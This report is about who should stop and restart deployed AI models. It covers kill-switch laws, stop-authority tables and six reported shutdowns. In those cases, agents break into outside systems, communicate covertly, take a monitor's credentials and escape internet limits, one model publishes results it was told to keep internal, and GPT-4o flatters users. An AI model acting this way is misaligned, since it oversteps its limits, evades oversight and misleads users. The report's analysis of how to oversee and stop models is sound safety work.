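Suppose that the model is off, the repair has failed, and each of the ten independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that it worked. If any of them may restart the model, there is a 65 per cent chance that somebody will. If two named people must agree, the chance is 1 per cent. It could be as high as 10 per cent if both rely on the same misleading test, so they should look at different evidence.

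When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, because one person who overestimates the benefit is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. It applies to stopping a model as well as restarting one, since the most anxious member of the group can switch off a healthy model. But colleagues can usually reverse that mistake quickly, whereas a wrongly restarted model may do permanent harm.

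Toyota's assembly plants let almost everyone stop the line. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader for help, and the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's station. The line then stops automatically unless the leader has dealt with the problem and cancelled the call. Mishina (1992), in a Harvard Business School case on Toyota's Kentucky plant, reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

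The shop could copy this by letting an employee's report pause one conversation and page the person on duty. If nobody answered within ten minutes, software would disable the tool involved. But the evidence for the cord is mostly descriptive. Toyota also trains its workers and manages its suppliers differently from many rivals, so it is hard to tell how much of its quality comes from the cord.

People who have the right to stop work don't always use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority, the right of any worker to halt a dangerous job, when the well blew out in April 2010, killing eleven people. Federal investigators concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the blowout. A 2018 study of such decisions by Weber and colleagues gives one likely reason in its title, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets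 done*.

An AI company could adopt, almost unchanged, the stop-work rule that US regulators introduced for offshore oil and gas in 2013. Under that rule, anyone on a facility may stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and whoever receives the instruction must comply immediately. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger is over, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

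### The cost of letting everyone stop

If each authorised person wrongly stops the agent once in five years, ten people will cause two needless stops a year and a thousand will cause 200. At £30,000 for each half-hour outage, the annual cost rises from £60,000 to £6 million. Each authorised person also adds an account that an attacker could steal and use for extortion, since it can switch off the whole service. An employee might also use the stop to win an argument about a product.

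The shop can avoid most of these problems by limiting how much each person can stop. If a thousand employees can each pause only one conversation, their mistakes will do little damage. Ten people on a rota might be able to disable a tool or the whole agent. The shop should still ask for a reason after every stop, and withdraw the right from anyone who repeatedly can't give one. It shouldn't punish honest mistakes, because that would discourage other employees from stopping the agent when they see a problem.

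When a junior employee stops an agent, it's safer to keep the agent off until the stop has been reviewed. If the manager hasn't answered after 30 minutes, the decision passes to a deputy. Letting the stop lapse after 30 minutes unless the manager confirms it would limit the downtime from a mistaken stop, but it would also restart a faulty agent if the manager was asleep.

### What developers' frameworks provide

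Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess dangerous capabilities and who approves a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees those decisions, and the board can reverse them. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in.

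Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether Anthropic pauses therefore depends partly on its rivals' progress, even if its own safety staff are worried.

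These frameworks mainly govern training and release. An engineer who sees dangerous replies at night needs a shorter document that lists the people who may withdraw a model customers already use. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes closer because it identifies the teams that must respond, but OpenAI wrote it for research models.

### The law in December 2026

In early December 2026, neither US federal law nor California law gave officials a power designed for shutting down AI models. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The table includes the main laws and proposals on stopping a model.

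| Measure | Who would hold the stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The deployer's staff, using controls that the provider must build | Enacted, but these duties don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Manage 2.4 | Whoever the organisation chooses | Voluntary guidance |
| California SB 1047 | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
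| California SB 53 | Not specified | In force |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, with orders from Homeland Security after an incident | Bill |
| US SAFE AI Act | The federal government, in emergencies | Outline |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | The developer first, then the state | Proposal |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

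*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The shop's refund agent probably falls into neither group. Separately, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

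The framework that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2023 recommends that organisations have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use. It also recommends that they assign responsibility for using those mechanisms. This item, Manage 2.4, covers more kinds of AI system than any of the bills, but a company can ignore it without penalty.

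In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch and submit to outside safety audits (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The bill would have left the company to decide when to use the switch. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, instead requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

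### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this federal bill on 23 July 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
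- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the government considers risky
- shut the model down completely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to turn this into a binding rule. While writing it, the Secretary would have to consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill leaves the choice open.

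The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outsiders and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Read literally, the revenue test would also exclude a model released this year, however capable it was. The Secretary could close these gaps through the bill's yearly updates to both definitions.

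Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these incidents "has occurred":

- The model, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
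- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Control is lost, which the bill defines as the model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The $100 million damage threshold is high. A fault that costs $5,000 a minute would take two weeks to reach it. The definition of lost control is much looser. It could cover many ordinary faults in which a model pursues something nobody intended, most of which are harmless, so its effect would depend heavily on how officials read it.

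None of this applies to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the Fable 5 affair, but the bill might not have permitted an order in either case. The break-in began during a test, and the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Officials could therefore argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, while OpenAI could argue that it still applied. In the Fable 5 case, researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards, and the bill's list of incidents does not include that.

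An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this through audits, inspections or the model's operating data. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that Homeland Security would get no direct access to a developer's servers.

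The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. If an order stopped all income from a model that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the company could lose nearly $1 billion over the seven days allowed for the petition and the decision.

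Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For the same company, the larger penalty is about 15 per cent of what it would lose each day by obeying, so the fine alone might not make it comply. The Attorney General could also ask a court to step in.

The bill's most serious gap concerns restarting, because it sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't specify what evidence would end one. Officials could presumably withdraw an order, but a company that accepted it and repaired its model would have no formal way to ask them to. The only petition the company can file is due within 48 hours, and a repair can take longer. Anthropic took about two weeks to develop the new classifier for Fable 5.

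### California's order and recommendations

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether the law should require a kill switch for frontier models (the most advanced ones), and whether an independent organisation should continually verify that the switch works. The order itself does not require a kill switch.

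The agencies recommended a duty on companies and a power for the state. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would work with their cloud providers to prepare containment procedures for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent organisations would periodically test the procedures, including by checking whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

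The developer would have to act first. The state could step in when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer "cannot or will not contain it", according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report, gives the standard as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing human control.

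California's proposal differs from the federal bill in three useful ways. The state could act on evidence of an imminent threat, whereas Homeland Security would have to wait for one of the listed incidents to occur. The state would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. As with the federal bill, an order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance.

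The proposal would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. The power to order an immediate stop is of little use to a state that learns of a fault after 15 days.

None of this was law at the start of December. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills that had not yet passed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. This is unlikely before January, according to the legislative expert Chris Micheli in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), because the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then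 adjourn until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office.

Independent checks of the switch will take longer. According to a California Senate press release, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary system of verification organisations. The September order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria those organisations must meet.

### Whether government should hold the button

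Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that Washington had to improvise in June with a trade instrument that allowed only inaction or a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. This is a strong argument for defining the power to stop a model in advance, whoever holds it. His office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. As his office describes it, the question was about the capability, so the result doesn't show that voters want the government to decide when to use it.

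Company control is weak mainly because the people deciding whether to stop the model earn money while it runs, and much of the harm may fall on others. A company may also be unable to contain its model, as the California agencies recognised. SB 1047 would have required companies to have a working shutdown switch but not to use it.

Government control also has weaknesses. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the triggers are matters of judgement, both California's "emergency" and the "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined on 19 November. An official without a clear test may hesitate during a real emergency, or use the power against a company that has annoyed the government. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of business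 continuity, since a single order, even a mistaken one, could interrupt every company that has built on the model.

California's sequence seems better. The company should normally act first because it knows more about the model and can reach it sooner, but the state needs the power to step in if the company fails to act. The law should describe events that can trigger an order before anyone is hurt, such as a model ignoring a shutdown command. It should also let the company ask for the order to end after a repair.

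### An authority table for the refund agent

The shop can apply the same principles on a small scale. Software may trigger any of the first four stops below, in addition to the people listed.

| Severity | Who may stop | How far | Who must be told | Who may restart, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doubtful reply or refund | The customer or any employee | That conversation or payment | The customer service employee on duty | That employee, after checking the order |
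| Repeated ordinary breaches, such as a misstated refund policy | Any customer service employee | Roll back the instructions and end open sessions | The customer service manager, within an hour | The manager, once the failed conversations pass with the repaired instructions |
| Wrong payments | Any employee on duty | The refund tool, for everyone | The head of finance and the on-call engineer, at once | The head of finance and an engineer who did not make the repair, once payment records match orders and the cause is known |
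| A data leak, or an agent that ignores a stop | Any employee on duty, or the cloud host at the shop's request | Network, model link and all credentials | The heads of security and the company, the developer, and any regulator or customer the law requires | The heads of security and the company, after an outside review, new credentials and a successful stop drill |
| The developer or a government withdraws the model | The developer or the government | Everything that uses that model | All staff, and customers with open requests | The shop, after the developer restores access and the returned version passes the startup gate |

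The last row needs a separate decision by the shop because the model may come back changed. Fable 5 returned with a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often, so an agent that depended on those requests could have failed in a new way.

An employee may disable the refund tool on a Saturday night without the head of finance's approval, but may not turn it back on alone. The table should name a deputy for everyone who may approve a restart, or the shop will be tempted to break its own rule when an approver is on holiday. The deputy should not be someone who wrote the repair or who is responsible for the sales target that the outage is hurting.

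If staff fix the symptom without finding the cause, the shop can restart the agent in a reduced form, for example by letting it answer questions while staff approve every refund. If an outage is itself dangerous, as with a model that translates emergency calls, the approvers may have to accept weaker evidence to restart the model and put a person on each call until they have better evidence. They should record their reasons.

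### Bringing the traffic back

Approval to restart should cover only the first stage of a gradual return. The shop normally gives a new version to a fifth of its customers for a day, but after a fault it has more reason to expect trouble and should go more slowly. With 500 conversations a day, it could use these stages:

| Stage | Share of customers | Length | Conversations | Fault rate with a 95% chance of appearing at least once |
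|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, staff approve every refund | 10% | 3 days | 150 | 1 in 50 |
| 2, staff approve refunds above £20 | 50% | 2 days | 500 | 1 in 170 |
| 3, normal limits | 100% | 6 days | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the shop's checks recognise the fault whenever it appears. If the fault that caused the stop returns at any stage, the agent is switched off and the repair starts again. Any other ordinary fault sends the agent back one stage. Staff should choose customers for the first stage at random, since volunteers or employees may ask easier questions than the customers who ran into the original fault.

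The same two people should approve each move to the next stage, using the payment records and graded conversations from the stage before. If they don't answer, the agent stays at its current stage. The full return takes 11 days, and for the first five the fallback must still serve between half and nine-tenths of the customers.

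## How deployed models have been stopped so far

OpenAI, xAI and AISI have published accounts of six stops that can be compared with the arrangements described so far. Two involved models that served the public. The others involved a model that only OpenAI's staff used, models being tested at AISI and at OpenAI, and a model that OpenAI was still training. No customers depended on the models in testing or training, but the people responsible still had to notice a fault, decide what to do and find every copy.

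### GPT-4o, a public model that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of the expert testers, who judge a new model by talking to it, felt before the release that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

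Under the suspend-or-wait rule, OpenAI should probably have given its testers' unease more weight, because delaying an optional update does little harm. If a day with a faulty update does ten times as much harm as a day without a good one, OpenAI should delay whenever the probability of a fault is above one in eleven. However, testers' unease is weak evidence if they feel uneasy about most updates, and OpenAI has not published how many updates worried its testers but turned out fine.

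After the release, staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, while many users complained. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, though it hasn't named the person who made the decision. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. A single server can load earlier weights much faster, so operators of large services should measure their own rollback time before they need to roll back.

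OpenAI went back to the earlier version, so it did not need to approve a restart. But it changed its rules for later releases so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the measurements look good and the only evidence is people's judgement.

ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had limited the update to a tenth of them until Sunday, about 450 million people would never have received it. Staff would still have had to read the complaints, because approval ratings were misleadingly favourable. The update's training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes contributed to the fault. Users' preference for agreeable answers therefore probably helped cause the sycophancy and then helped the update pass its trial.

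### Grok, a public bot with old instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers users of the social network X when they tag it. Late on 7 July 2025, xAI changed software around the bot and accidentally restored discarded instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then published antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler.

According to the account xAI published on 12 July, the company noticed the bot's bad replies on the morning of 8 July, the same day users were sharing screenshots of them. That afternoon, about 16 hours after the change that caused them, xAI disabled the bot's replies on X. It did not name who made the decision. The company didn't have to withdraw the underlying model because the fault was in the bot's instructions. By 12 July it had removed those instructions and reworked the software around the bot.

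A test prompt sent straight to the model would have missed this fault. A polite test post sent through the bot might have missed it too, because Grok's replies depended on the post it was answering. Grading live replies would have worked better and raised few privacy problems, because the replies were already public. A grader running overnight could have paused the bot several hours before xAI's staff did.

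### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI noticed them because it was monitoring this limited use, and it paused access. It has not published when access was paused or who ordered it, so nobody outside the company can tell how quickly it stopped the model.

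In one case, a model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat channel but published them on a public website. Staff quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants in the contest it was meant for had already seen it and used the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it.

Each step of a long task can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something the user would have forbidden. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that checks the sequence of steps as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Leaving that decision to a person is sound, but the user wants the task finished and may be too willing to continue. A colleague with no stake in the result would be a better judge.

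Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one of these, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. That rating seems too low, because the same command might succeed next time.

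By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had observed no serious breach in that time. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions, but it hasn't published the number of false trips.

### AISI's tests of 28 July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at AISI acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one by testing seven models across the two in 122 runs. The institute's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began.

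The team running the test soon found that one agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. AISI declared a security incident and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

Ending every run was sensible, because the alert came from one run but a later review found unauthorised actions in ten. Of the 19 actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. If AISI had stopped only the run that set off the alert, any other faulty run still in progress would have continued. Stopping every run also did little harm, because no customers were using these models.

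Detection was slow because AISI relied on general network monitoring and had no software tracking this test as it ran. AISI plans to add monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Staff will also have to justify giving a test internet access and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. AISI presented these as changes to its practice and did not set formal conditions for restarting the tests.

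A maintainer of the software project also spotted the malicious code and rejected it, which limited the damage, but AISI's investigation began with its own alert. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI took much longer to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, although it had more warnings. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and gives times in UTC.

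| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July incident don't learn what it means |
| 27 June | Monitoring software reports unusual scanning of the internal network | On-call staff trace it to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring software raises an alert after a shared service fails | Staff take the service offline and cancel the agents' credentials, and tests resume on 7 July |
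| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring software reports unusual use of internal accounts | Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff connect the test with the break-in | OpenAI blocks the test and cuts network access |

The decision on 27 June was the most serious mistake, but it was harder to judge at the time. The agents' task in the test was to attack software, so scanning may have looked like part of it. The on-call staff needed to know both what an agent was doing and what the test allowed it to do.

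The restart on 7 July was harder to defend. Staff had repaired the weakness they knew about, but the people in charge didn't understand that the agents had been communicating with one another. The agents regained internet access early on 8 July. Under the authority table for the refund agent, staff can restore the refund tool only once they know the cause of a fault. A similar rule would have kept these tests off for longer.

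Hugging Face noticed a break-in by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

On 19 July, staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the test. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted afterwards, a page sent half an hour after the alert would have led to a pause by 13:03, unless staff had shown that the alarm was false. The agents' next major step, reading 956 stored secrets, is dated 14:43. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Agents that obtain a detector's credentials may be able to interfere with it, which is a practical reason to keep the human stop independent of the detector.

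The shutdown then continued over several days. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using this family of models was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. An up-to-date list of every copy would have shortened that search.

OpenAI already had software that monitored most of its internal coding agents' reasoning, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that this software did not cover the tests in question. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning deserves some caution, because the company improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation and they may do less well against a new kind of fault.

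OpenAI approves restarts one workload at a time, with conditions on network access, monitoring and review. In August it also paused part of its training, citing the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It held back its largest planned training run while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many workloads would stay paused until staff moved them to safer systems, and that safety research would move first.

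### An automatic stop that failed in September

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. Monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this failure caused confusion about whether anyone should stop the run. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

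Parts of the stop worked in this case, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called a failed kill switch. The detector raised an alarm, and staff could end the run once they decided to. The automatic stop failed, which also slowed the people who were meant to back it up. Staff who expect software to act may assume nothing is wrong when it doesn't.

Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had promised clearer rules about who could stop a run. Such rules should explicitly require the person on duty to stop the run at once if an automatic stop should have fired and hasn't, and to find out why later. The control panel should also show whether the software judged the run acceptable, tried to stop it and failed, or never received the alert. OpenAI's newer Control Room system is much faster but needs regular testing just as much.

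Within a week, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and trying again to break through its own defences. It will not resume training the model involved, whose training already penalised this behaviour. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's security improvements after the July break-in had proved insufficient.

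### Models held back before release

In September, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found problems with keeping to the assigned task, getting permission for certain actions and reporting completed work to the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told British MPs the model "didn't refuse enough". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

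The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback that bad behaviour could block a launch. It was also easier than withdrawing a model in use, because a company that holds a model back loses future sales but doesn't force customers to replace a service that has suddenly gone.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026 and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the six-week delay a proactive step and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. The pause did not cover models that customers already used. Between October and early December,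 no developer appears to have announced withdrawing a public model for bad behaviour.

### The six stops compared

| Model and its use | First noticed by | Time until somebody or something noticed | Time from notice to stop | What went off | What allowed a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, public | Users and staff | Up to 3 days | Hours for new instructions, up to 2 days for the full rollback | The update | The earlier version took over, and the update did not return |
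| Grok, public | Users and staff | Overnight | Several hours | Replies on X | Removal of the old instructions |
| OpenAI's long-running model, internal | Not published | Not published | Not published | Access to the model | New safeguards and a replay test |
| AISI's agents, under test | Software | Up to 3 days | Within an hour | Every run | No conditions published |
| OpenAI's agents in July, under test | Staff | 2 to 5 weeks | About 8 weeks, or 5½ hours from the last alert | The test, then the whole model family | Review of each workload |
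| OpenAI's agent in September, in training | Software | Not published | About 2½ hours after a person acknowledged the alert | The run, then other work with the most capable models | A confirmed repair and more security tests, but not for the model involved |

People noticed the fault first in three cases and software did in two. Both faults that people noticed in public models concerned what the model said, as did Anthropic's faults in 2025, which users noticed in the quality of the answers. Software was best at detecting unusual network activity. This supports using logs to detect data leaks and forbidden actions, and graders and complaints to detect bad replies.

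AISI took much longer to detect its fault than to act on it, so better monitoring would have helped it most. At OpenAI in July, deciding took longer than detecting: staff had noticed the behaviour by late May but didn't begin stopping the test until 54 days later. More alerts would have achieved little without somebody who understood them and was expected to act. In the GPT-4o case, counting from the release, OpenAI spent most of the time recognising the fault, but if the testers' unease counts as detection, it had a warning before any ordinary user was affected.

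AISI's staff may have acted faster than OpenAI's because they soon found clear evidence of an attack on a real project, while OpenAI's staff saw scanning and unusual account activity, which were harder to interpret. Both were running tests and had no customers to disappoint, so the ease of stopping a test does not explain the difference. An alert that includes the agent's instructions, its recent actions and the outside systems it has contacted would make it easier to decide whether to stop.

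People made the decision in every case where the decision-maker is clear, and software alone withdrew none of the public models. Anthropic's staff also carried out the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on a government order. OpenAI reported on its status page that an interaction between automated systems that allocate computing capacity had disrupted several public models for about 30 minutes, but this was an accidental fault unrelated to the models' behaviour. There is therefore no public case in which an automatic check withdrew a whole public model for its behaviour, and no direct evidence of how well such a stop would work.

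### Missing faults and missing false trips

Software made two of the five detections, but five cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The cases are far from random, since four of the six stops happened at OpenAI and every account comes from an organisation with a reputation to protect.

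A model won't be stopped for a fault that nobody notices. AISI is now searching its earlier tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. OpenAI's investigators found that its agents first wrote a file to the shared service on 20 April, about five weeks before staff saw the messages. They discovered this only because a later disaster prompted them to look.

Other people may also learn of a fault long after the company does. An OpenAI agent researching public health spending gained unauthorised access to Australian government systems on 18 June 2026. UA.News reports that the Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said other companies would decide whether to disclose weaknesses that OpenAI's agents had found in their systems.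 Some incidents may therefore stay private even if OpenAI wants to publish them.

The six cases also include no stop that was clearly needless, but a company has little reason to announce that it switched off a healthy model for ten minutes. OpenAI's efforts to reduce interruptions by its monitor suggest that needless stops do happen. Without a count of them, nobody can use these cases to choose a threshold.

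The same gap makes it hard to judge the staff who let a model keep running. If OpenAI's on-call team had correctly dismissed 200 similar alerts before wrongly dismissing the one on 27 June, its error rate would be about half a per cent, but outsiders would know only about the error. The same mistake would look much worse if the team had seen only two alerts and dismissed both.
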